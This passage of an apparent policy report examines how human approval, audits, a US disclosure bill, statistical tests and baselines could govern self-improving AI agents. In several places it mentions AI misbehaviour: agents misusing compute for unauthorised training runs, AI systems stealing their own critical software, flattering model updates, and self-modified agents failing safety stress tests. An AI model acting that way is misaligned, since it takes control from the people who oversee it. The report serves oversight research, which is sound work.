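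Approval also makes someone responsible for the change. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues, in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more carefully and relied less on automation. Approval also leaves a record that lets an investigator find out after a failure who accepted the change, what test results they saw and which version to restore. An OpenClaw user whose agent rewrites a skill without keeping the old version has no such record.

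### What a workshop of 2025 asked for

The hard part is deciding what the approver has to do. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, from April 2025, was written partly to answer this question. It came from a two-day workshop where 20 participants from universities, industry, civil society and government reached general agreement on two thresholds, with two recommendations for each.

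A developer crosses the first threshold when AI agents automate most of its internal research and engineering. The test is whether the company would lose more productivity by giving up its agents than by laying off half of its software engineers and researchers. By that point, the participants recommend, developers should:

- thoroughly understand the safety-critical details of how they train and test their systems and establish that they are safe
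- have reliable tools to detect agents that seriously misuse computing power, for example by starting unauthorised training runs

The second threshold is the point at which AI agents can rapidly reach catastrophic capabilities, perhaps within a year, with little computing power and no more help than a handful of people with generic technical skills could give. "Catastrophic" here means able to disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people. Before then, developers should:

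- quickly tell their home governments about any potentially catastrophic risk that comes from AI-accelerated research
- secure their critical software against theft, including by the AI systems themselves

The paper calls the meaning of meaningful approval unclear, and none of the four recommendations defines it. The recommendation on understanding comes closest, but it goes beyond approval, since an engineer can approve a training run without knowing how it works. The thresholds would also be hard to write into a statute, and the participants call them "communication tools, not triggers for action". A company could hardly measure the first threshold unless it tried working without its agents. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* likewise finds no consensus on which signals should trigger closer monitoring or a pause.

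The paper describes two routes to runaway improvement. An AI might improve its own algorithms, which would at least give people new designs to review. Or it might learn through a fixed mechanism, for example by writing training data, training on it and so becoming better at writing training data. SEAL does this on a small scale. The second route is a problem for standing approval, because people could approve the mechanism once, and understand every line of its code, without limiting how capable the model becomes. That is a good reason to attach an expiry date or a ceiling to any standing approval, though the participants call both routes speculative, so this isn't evidence that a runaway loop is near.

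### How well people review automated work

The best evidence on whether people pay attention to what they approve comes from coding agents. Most of it is about single commands and pieces of code, not changes an agent makes to itself, but the reviewer's job is similar.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests. Most of those commands are probably safe, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study, without telling the testers which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the software replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after seeing 50 or more requests.

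An automatic classifier, which Anthropic now uses by default in place of these requests, blocked 89% of the same commands. On these figures, a law requiring human approval would require the much weaker check. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result, though, since the classifier lets its agent work for longer without interruption. The testers may also have been less careful than engineers responsible for a real system, because they worked in an environment built for the study, where a mistake could not damage their own projects. However, Anthropic's data from real sessions supports the same conclusion. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't asked for was more than twice as common under manual approval.

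A classifier is itself an AI system, so developers who used one to approve changes to other AI systems would still need a reason to trust the classifier. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* advises developers not to let AI systems assess safety evidence without a compelling reason to trust those systems. A sensible compromise is to let software block the obvious dangers and have people make a small number of important decisions. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

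The same data suggests that people review more actively when the decision is larger. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of its requests to run a command. They may reject a plan because they want something different, so this doesn't show that they would notice a dangerous one. Still, the difference supports the British draft's preference for approval before each stage of direction or design rather than at every small step.

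Studies of code review also find that many changes are merged without anyone else's review or approval. Programmers usually submit a change as a pull request, which someone can inspect before merging it into the main program. In open-source projects, *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of merged pull requests that people had written with AI received no review or comment from anyone else. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) found that, in a sample of 2,019 pull requests, 95% were merged by their own author and 90% had no approval from any other account. Some of these programmers may have been working alone, with nobody to ask for a review.

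Company employees can ask colleagues to review a change, but those colleagues are busy. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) describes a company where AI came to write about 90% of pull requests. The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer's load doubled. The share of pull requests with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%. The share that programmers later reversed stayed stable, so the company reviewed less without visible harm. But programmers only reverse a change when they notice a fault, and a fault in a model's training code may be much harder to notice than a broken web page.

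Familiarity may also make reviewers more lenient. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) analysed 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' code, and found that they approved more of it as they gained experience. Their approval of human-written code fell over the same period. The paper can't establish that familiarity was the cause, because the agents were also updated that year and their code may have deserved the higher approval rate. Giving reviewers an AI assistant may not help. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites a controlled study in which AI-written reviews helped expert developers find additional minor faults, but not additional serious ones, and saved them no time.

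### Approval without understanding

Even an attentive reviewer may not understand what she is approving. Bodkin and colleagues call approval of AI-written output without comprehension "meaningless", and argue that companies must maintain human understanding to comply meaningfully with the Beijing red line. They quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote that he barely looks at raw code any more. "Meaningless" is too strong, since an engineer who doesn't understand a change can still stop it when a test fails, though she can't tell whether the tests covered the right things.

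The proposed remedy is the comprehension audit, which resembles the oral examination of a doctoral thesis. An independent auditor would pick a piece of work, such as a new training recipe or an experiment, and question the people responsible for it. They could not use AI during the meeting, and between them they would have to thoroughly understand the design, how the code behaves and how the work was done. If they failed, they would have to stop developing it and hold back any release that depends on it until they fixed the problem. After repeated failures, the unit would have its permission to release anything suspended and would have to withdraw affected releases.

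The auditors would check only a sample, so the method could handle a large volume of work. It would also give approvers a strong reason to learn what they are signing. But it is still a proposal, and the evidence that it would improve understanding comes from other settings, such as the experiment on accountability.

The audit also deliberately doesn't require anyone to explain a model's internal workings or the root causes of its behaviour beyond what the industry generally understands. This is fair, because nobody could pass otherwise. But the engineer responsible for the coding assistant's overnight retraining could then pass by explaining the recipe, the data and the tests, without knowing what the retrained model had learned. An audit would therefore work well on a new scoring rule or a rewritten scaffold, and less well on the thousandth checkpoint from the same recipe.

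A change can be dangerous even if a competent person approved it in good faith. OpenAI's staff approved the flattering GPT-4o update, and a person reading the agents' notes in *The Memory Trap* could not reliably have picked out the harmful ones. Approval shows who accepted a risk without measuring it, so any law based on approval would also need a test for dangerous skills, as the British draft has.

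### Five million notes a day

Some changes are too numerous for people to approve one by one, but new versions of a model may be few enough. Suppose the coding assistant's operator releases a new version of the model every five hours, or just under five a day. If an engineer spends an hour on each, reading test results and trying the model on difficult cases, a small team working in shifts could approve them all.

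Now suppose that the assistant has a million users and that each user's copy writes five notes a day. At 30 seconds a note, the reviewers' work comes to:

1,000,000 × 5 × 30 seconds = 150 million seconds ≈ 41,700 hours a day

With eight-hour shifts, the operator would need about 5,200 reviewers on duty every day. Thirty seconds is also little time to judge how a note might affect a future task.

Users could review the notes themselves. Five notes a day would take each user two and a half minutes, which is manageable, and users know their own projects better than a hired reviewer would. But if Anthropic's testers are any guide, few users would keep reading carefully. The operator could also blame the user when something went wrong, because the user had clicked "approve".

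Sampling would take fewer reviewers, about 52 if the operator checked 1% of the notes. Suppose that one note in 100,000 contains the same dangerous instruction, or 50 notes a day. The sample would include one of them every two days on average. If reviewers recognised it only 13.6% of the time, as the testers did with dangerous commands, they would take about 15 days to find the first one, and agents would have saved about 735 others by then. Sampling can reveal a recurring fault, but it can't serve as approval, because nearly every note takes effect before anyone sees it.

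Case-by-case approval makes most sense for infrequent changes that affect many people, such as a new training recipe, a new scoring rule or an entry in a shared skill library. If a law required it for every private note an agent writes, in practice either agents would stop keeping notes or people would carelessly approve millions of them.

### A bill to measure unreviewed work

Governments don't know how much AI development happens without human review. The *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would add a disclosure requirement to every new agreement under which a developer lets the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) evaluate its most advanced systems before release. The developer would have to disclose, on request, how much AI had helped to develop the system. Evaluators could ask for figures the company already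 keeps, an estimate of how much AI had done "without human review", and the method behind that estimate. They would also have to test whether the system could carry out AI research autonomously.

The bill's sponsors are the Democrat George Whitesides and the Republican Pat Harrigan. In *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, Whitesides' office presents the bill as a response to a July statement by more than 1,300 employees of AI companies, who asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Unlike the proposed bans, the bill does not prohibit developers from doing anything. It creates no new mandates and leaves participation voluntary, according to Harrigan's office in *Congressman Pat Harrigan Co-Leads Bipartisan Bill to Track Self-Improving AI* (2026).

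This makes the bill easier to pass but also easier to avoid, because a developer that dislikes the questions can decline to sign an agreement. NIST could not sign one without the disclosure clause, so it would then lose the evaluation as well as the figures. The bill would also miss most changes after release, since it covers evaluations before deployment but not the notes or nightly updates that follow.

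Its main weakness for judging approval is that it doesn't define "human review". A company could count code as reviewed even if an employee had clicked through it in two seconds. Evaluators would learn more if they also asked how long reviewers spent and how often they refused. The bill introduces its list of disclosures with "such as", so evaluators could probably ask for this without an amendment. Even a rough estimate of the share of unreviewed work would be useful if the company calculated it the same way each year, because a rise would suggest that approval was becoming a formality.

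Whitesides introduced the bill, H.R. 10180, on 27 August 2026, and it went to the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology (OurCongress, *To amend the National Institute of Standards and Technology Act*, 2026). That committee had cleared other AI bills in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Like the Sanders bill, H.R. 10180 will lapse in January unless Congress passes it first.

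Stricter rules may follow in the new Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a revision of another bill, the FRONTIER Act, that would add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that Representative Ro Khanna plans a bill to prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until federal safeguards are in place. His bill would apply to a model's capabilities, so an engineer's approval would not be enough to make such a model lawful.

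## Telling routine adaptation from capability growth

A person's approval of a change doesn't show whether the change made the system more capable. In 2019 Ramana Kumar, a safety researcher at DeepMind, suggested distinguishing ordinary learning, in which a system gets better at a task during training, from true self-improvement, in which it can fundamentally change its own design (Creighton 2019, *The Unavoidable Problem of Self-Improvement in AI*). By this test the Darwin Gödel Machine improves itself, but Cursor's Composer would not count as self-improving even if live training taught it to break into networks.

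Kumar also considered permitting only safe kinds of self-improvement, such as software updates. He thought that sorting safe from unsafe would require understanding deep enough to probably solve the whole problem. He may be right if the sorting must never fail, but a law can use criteria that are usually right, as long as they don't misclassify the dangerous cases. The table compares ten systems on eight criteria.

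| System | What changes | Computing used | Limits set beforehand | Measured gain in dangerous skills | Transfer to new tasks | Reaches other copies | Can be undone | Improves the process of improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | Weights | Not published | Release tests, none for flattery | None reported | Not reported | All users | Yes, in about a day | No |
| Cursor's Tab and Composer | Weights | Not published | Fixed training method | None reported | Not reported | All users | Yes, from a checkpoint | No |
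| SEAL | Weights | Under 10²⁰ FLOP | Fixed training method | None reported | To similar texts | No | Yes | Yes, for two rounds |
| Test-time training | Weights, for one session | About 10¹⁵ FLOP a document | Fixed update rule | None reported | None that lasts | No | Automatically | No |
| Memory in ChatGPT and Claude | Notes | No training | A few barred subjects in Claude | None reported | Little | Only through later training | Mostly, by deleting | No |
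| Voyager | Skill library | No training | Fixed procedure | None reported | To a new game world | If someone copies it | Yes | Slightly, as skills build on skills |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Scaffold | No training, but $22,000 a run | Isolated, own code only | None reported | To other models and tests | If someone copies it | Yes, from its archive | Yes |
| Hyperagents | Scaffold and improvement procedure | No training | Fixed scoring | None reported | To grading mathematics | If someone copies it | Yes, from earlier versions | Yes |
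| OpenClaw | Instructions and skills | No training | Few by default | None reported | Not measured | If the user publishes it | Depends on the version | Possibly |
| Fibresolve's second version | An added model | Not published | FDA change plan | Not relevant | No, one disease | All its users | Yes, it still contains the first | No |

The column on dangerous skills matters most for a ban, but it is empty. The misevolution experiments don't fill it because they mostly measured whether agents would carry out harmful requests, not whether they had become capable of carrying out harder ones.

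### How each criterion sorts the cases

A rule that treats changes to text as routine and changes to weights as capability growth correctly classifies a note about a user's diet as routine, but it misses the capability growth in the Darwin Gödel Machine, whose weights never changed. Counting training compute would miss it too, though it may identify a heavily retrained model such as Composer 2.

Preset limits work well for Fibresolve, whose second version does the same job with slightly different accuracy, but badly for the patient monitor in the FDA's scenario, which gained a new ability from a planned retraining.

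Transfer to new tasks distinguishes Voyager from an agent that has only memorised answers, but it doesn't always indicate capability growth. Remembering which underwater camera a user owns, for example, also helps ChatGPT with questions she has never asked before. Testing on new users as well as new tasks would rule out most such cases.

Checking whether a change reaches other copies is a good way to distinguish a private note from an entry in a shared skill library, but it doesn't reliably show whether capability has grown. The flattering version of GPT-4o reached all users, yet it was not noticeably more capable than the version before it.

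Reversibility is a good criterion for test-time training, whose changes vanish when the session ends, but a poor one for MOSS, a system that rewrites the source code of agents such as OpenClaw. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) says that MOSS requires the user's approval before deploying a change and can restore the old version if the new one fails its health checks. An agent that had become far more capable would presumably pass those checks.

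One test is whether a change improves the process of improvement. This test identifies hyperagents, which transferred their skill at improving agents to a new domain. It works less well for SEAL, a small experiment that would count as the start of a runaway process under a strict rule.

A test of dangerous skills would flag the coding assistant that can break into a company's network after three months of retraining, but not hyperagents, because the British draft's list of skills doesn't include improving other agents.

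### The Utility-Learning Tension

A theoretical result suggests a further criterion, which is how flexible an agent could make itself. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents*, ask when an agent that rewrites itself can still learn reliably from data. They divide the agent's state at time t into five parts:

ℓ_t = (A_t, H_t, Z_t, F_t, M_t)

A is the learning algorithm, H is the family of rules the agent can choose from, Z is its architecture and F is the kind of computer it runs on. M is the procedure for choosing which edits to try and accept. The agent makes an edit when it can prove that the edit immediately raises its utility, a score that depends on how well the agent fits its data.

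The tension arises because a larger family of rules can usually fit the existing data better, so the agent has a reason to keep enlarging it. But a family flexible enough to fit anything also fits the noise. The usual measure of this flexibility is the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that a family can sort into two classes in every possible way. Straight lines on a page have a VC dimension of 3 because they can split the three corners of a triangle however they are labeled, but there is no set of four points for which they can do the same.

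The guarantee at stake is that, given enough examples, the agent will probably pick a rule nearly as good as the best one in its family, whatever the data look like. Wang and colleagues prove that this guarantee survives self-modification if and only if

sup VC(H′) < ∞

where H′ ranges over every family that the agent's edits could reach, and sup is the upper limit of their VC dimensions. The number of examples needed grows with the VC dimension, so if one cap covers all the reachable families, one amount of data is enough for all of them. Without a cap, no amount is enough. Changes to the architecture matter only through the family of rules they produce, and no improvement in the learning algorithm can compensate for unlimited flexibility.

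To stay within the boundary, they propose a test with two gates. The agent accepts an edit only if it meets both conditions:

error(new) ≤ error(old) − (2ε + τ)

capacity(new) ≤ K(m)

The errors are measured on a separate validation set, ε allows for chance variation in that set, and τ is a further margin. K(m) caps flexibility and may rise with the number of training examples, m. With high probability, each accepted edit reduces the true error by at least τ, so the number of edits is limited. An agent that starts with an error of 50% and could at best reach 10% can make at most 40 edits if τ is one percentage point.

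In one small experiment, a program fitted increasingly complicated curves to 150 training examples. Its error on new examples reached 40.9% without the gates and 35.0% with them. The researchers had flipped 35% of the labels at random, so no rule could have done much better than 35%.

### How far the result fits large models

Several of the assumptions fit a product in use poorly. The proofs require every example to come independently from one unchanging source, but programmers' code changes, and an assistant's suggestions influence what they write next. The proofs also consider changes to only one of the agent's five parts at a time. Wang and colleagues expect real agents to change several at once and call for a single cap on the whole system, but nobody yet has a practical way to calculate one.

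Taken literally, the condition also excludes almost no real agents. An agent with N bits of storage can produce at most 2ᴺ different rules, and a family of that size has a VC dimension of at most N. Every real agent therefore meets the condition unless it can keep acquiring storage. The cap matters in practice only if it is small compared with the amount of data, and for large models it isn't. One bound the researchers suggest for neural networks is proportional to W log W, where W is the number of weights. Leaving out the constant, that is more than 700 billion for a model with 30 billion weights, and the guarantee would require even more examples.

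The theory doesn't explain why large models work well on new examples. The researchers reply that one oversized model may be fine, but an agent that expands itself over hundreds of edits accumulates risk. This is plausible, but their evidence for it comes from the small experiments.

The theorem concerns reliable learning rather than dangerous ability, which is a more basic problem for lawmakers. Cursor's retraining never changed the number of weights, so a cap on flexibility would allow it even if the model became expert at breaking into systems. For agents with tools, the researchers suggest measuring flexibility by the size of the function library. A large library of harmless scripts could then exceed the cap while a small library of dangerous ones stayed under it.

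*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) applies the result more directly to safety. It treats safety training as one more thing an agent has to learn, so an agent that has expanded without limit may no longer generalize correctly from a finite number of corrections. That would be a reason to worry about self-modification even when no dangerous skill improves, though the same doubts about large models apply.

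The two-gate test contains useful ideas even if the theorem doesn't carry over. The operator fixes the thresholds before seeing the results, and an update must do more than exceed the noise. The second requirement is hard to meet because the noise is large.

### Why small updates escape measurement

Suppose the coding assistant repairs half of 500 test programs. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of such a score, which is its typical distance from the assistant's true success rate:

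SE = √(s(1 − s)/n) = √(0.5 × 0.5/500) ≈ 2.2 percentage points

Here, s is the score and n is the number of tasks. The difference between two independent runs has a standard error √2 times as large, about 3.2 points. At the usual 95% level, the runs must differ by 1.96 standard errors, or about 6 points, to show that one version is better.

Suppose each update raises the true success rate by 0.1 points. With a new version every five hours, 20 updates add 2 points in about four days. Comparing neighbouring versions would not show this gain, and comparing the first version with the last probably wouldn't either. By Miller's method, the operator would need about 9,800 tasks for an 80% chance of detecting the 2-point gain with independent runs, and about 3.9 million to detect the 0.1-point gain from a single update.

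When test tasks are related, the simple estimate of a score's standard error can be too low. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the true standard error was three times the simple estimate. Bugs from the same program may be related in a similar way.

Frequent testing also produces false alarms. If an operator tested each of a year's 1,752 versions against the previous one at the 95% confidence level, it would find about 88 significant differences even if nothing had changed. Published rankings have a similar problem. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, reanalysed a ranking of nine models and found that three of the eight gaps between adjacent models were not significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

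Growth in a skill is easier to detect while the skill is rare. If the assistant can break into only 2% of 500 test networks, the standard error is about 0.6 percentage points, and a rise of about 1.7 points would be detectable. This estimate is rough because it rests on ten successes, but it suggests that regulators should test dangerous skills while they are still rare.

### Paired tests

The operator can reduce the noise by giving both versions the same tasks and comparing the results task by task. Similar models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks, so much of the luck in the choice of tasks cancels out. Sida Wang (2025) measured this on many pairs of models in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*. On SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 tasks, the standard error of a paired difference is about the same as that of a single score.

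Most of the remaining noise comes from models answering differently each time. For two training runs that began from the same checkpoint, averaging 36 attempts at each task would cut the error to about 0.24 of its previous size. Applied to the coding assistant, these figures give:

| Test on 500 tasks | Difference needed | Updates of 0.1 points | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent runs | 6.2 points | 62 | 13 days |
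| Paired, one attempt per task | 4.4 points | 44 | 9 days |
| Paired, 36 attempts per task | 1.0 point | 11 | 2 days |

The test has only about an even chance of detecting a true gain equal to the figure in the table. The most precise test takes 18,000 attempts per version, which would cost about $1,500 at the price the Darwin Gödel Machine's developers paid for programming exercises. A large company could afford that every five hours. An operator could save money by averaging over several consecutive versions, as Sida Wang does with five, but would then notice a change later.

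A careful operator would also check that the test finds no difference between two samples from an unchanged model, as Kaplan (2026) does in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*. When Kaplan's method finds no change, it also reports how large a change it could have missed. Regulators should ask for that figure, because "no significant difference" may only mean that the test was too small to detect one.

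### A fixed baseline and a cap on change

No practical paired test will detect a gain of 0.1 points, so a new version has to be compared with one older than its immediate predecessor. Statisticians call the same problem in medicine "bio-creep". Each drug in a series can be slightly worse than the one before and still pass a comparison with it.

In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated a series of updates to software that learns. Each proposed update lowered one measure of accuracy by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, alternating which measure fell. When a policy compared each update only with the latest approved version, both measures fell well below their starting values.

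Comparing updates only with the original version caused a different problem. In another simulation, the proposed models improved for 15 rounds and then alternated between getting worse and getting better. The policy approved almost everything, presumably because a version that had lost much of its progress could still match the original. Comparing each update with every approved version controlled both problems. The method assumes a stable population of patients, and *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) warns that such error controls fail when the data change over time.

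A law on capability growth needs different baselines for its maximum and minimum scores. The baseline for the maximum should be the version a regulator last examined, and it should change only after another examination. For the minimum scores, on safety and accuracy, the operator should compare each new version with every approved version, so that earlier progress doesn't hide a later decline.

The test for the maximum could reverse the one that Fibresolve passed:

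upper confidence limit of (new score − baseline score) < allowed gain

This puts the burden of proof on the operator. Suppose the allowed gain in repairing programs is 5 points. With independent runs on 500 tasks, an unchanged system would pass only about 35% of the time, because noise alone could exceed the cap. With the most precise paired test, it would pass almost every time. A company that wanted to keep updating its product would therefore have a reason to test well, whereas a rule that blocked only statistically significant gains would reward small, noisy tests.

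An average score can also stay level while the system changes a lot. If the assistant gained 3 points from tasks about security holes and lost 3 from tasks about documentation, its average wouldn't change. Cai and colleagues calculate an upper limit on the total change in performance over a series of accepted updates, adding losses on each task to the total instead of subtracting them from gains. They want agents to keep improving, so they accept an update only if gains on tasks the agent used to fail outweigh any losses elsewhere. But a regulator could set a threshold for the same total and require a new review once the system reached it.

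Setting a separate limit for each skill would also help. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) takes this approach to changes in an agent's configuration, using several protected capabilities instead of one overall score.

### Tests of the whole system

A baseline that covers only a model's weights would miss changes to its notes, skills and scaffolds. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents EvoPathBench, a test in which the model stays fixed while its memories or skills change. The researchers freeze the memories or skills after each of five learning opportunities and test the agent on tasks it can't learn from. They compare it with an agent that had the same experience but saved nothing. If a gain disappears when they retest the agent with its memory switched off, the memory caused the gain.

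On simulated trading tasks, seven of the nine learning methods did better than the non-learning agent when the new tasks were similar to those they had practised, but four of those seven did worse than it when the researchers changed how information appeared or whom the agent traded against. So most of the apparent growth in capability was adaptation to familiar conditions. The results may not carry over to coding or hacking, but the same experimental design would work there.

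*SEABench* (2026) also compares each self-modified agent with an unmodified copy, on both ability and safety. Task completion rose from 35.7% to 47.2% of 720 tests. Under stress tests, the modified agents failed on safety in 1,105 of 3,435 attempts, compared with 833 for the copies.

Zhao and colleagues retested their agents every 20 steps and found that safety fell sharply at the start, so an operator should begin testing as soon as an agent starts to learn. Regular records would help investigators find when a decline began. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) recommends recording each change so that a series of records can reveal gradual drift.

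Testers also have to try different settings. Kaplan trained a small reasoning model on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. When up to three quarters of the advice was harmful, the model's answers to test questions looked no worse than those of a model trained on correct advice. When he switched off its reasoning, the same weights gave steadily worse answers as the harmful share rose. He used two small models and measured their inclinations, not their skills, but an operator who tested only the default setting could miss a dangerous skill in the same way.

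### Which criteria work best together

The best combination is a test that measures gains in dangerous skills since a fixed baseline and a test of whether the system has become better at improving itself. The skills test detects unintended gains, including those from approved retraining. The self-improvement test can detect a loop like the Darwin Gödel Machine before it acquires any skill on a regulator's list. Operators should run both tests on the whole system, and run them more often when a change reaches many copies. The other criteria are more useful for deciding which systems to test than for judging the results.

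Developers can measure whether an agent is getting better at improving itself. The Darwin Gödel Machine paper does this by comparing its full method with a version in which the original agent makes every change. A law could require anyone who runs a self-improvement loop to make this comparison with equal budgets, and to stop for review if the performance gap between the two versions keeps growing.

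By these criteria, ordinary personal memory, session-long learning, Tab and Fibresolve are routine adaptation. So is the GPT-4o update, which was a bad product decision but not capability growth. The Darwin Gödel Machine and hyperagents do count as capability growth, although their gains so far are modest.

Whether Composer shows routine adaptation or capability growth remains disputed for lack of evidence, though testing how well its checkpoints can break into systems would probably settle the question. SEAL is harder to classify because it did improve its own process of improvement, but then largely stopped making gains. A threshold would exempt SEAL, but nobody knows where to set one.

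The dispute over Voyager is about the purpose of the law. Voyager's skill library is capability growth, but none of the skills is dangerous outside Minecraft. A law that forbids AI to improve itself would cover Voyager, even though a law meant to prevent catastrophes should not.

For OpenClaw, the criteria are clear enough, but nobody is in a position to apply them. Few users could run 500 test tasks, let alone run each one 36 times. Its developers could test the default learning process on sample tasks before release. That would show what a typical copy might learn, but not what any particular copy had learned.
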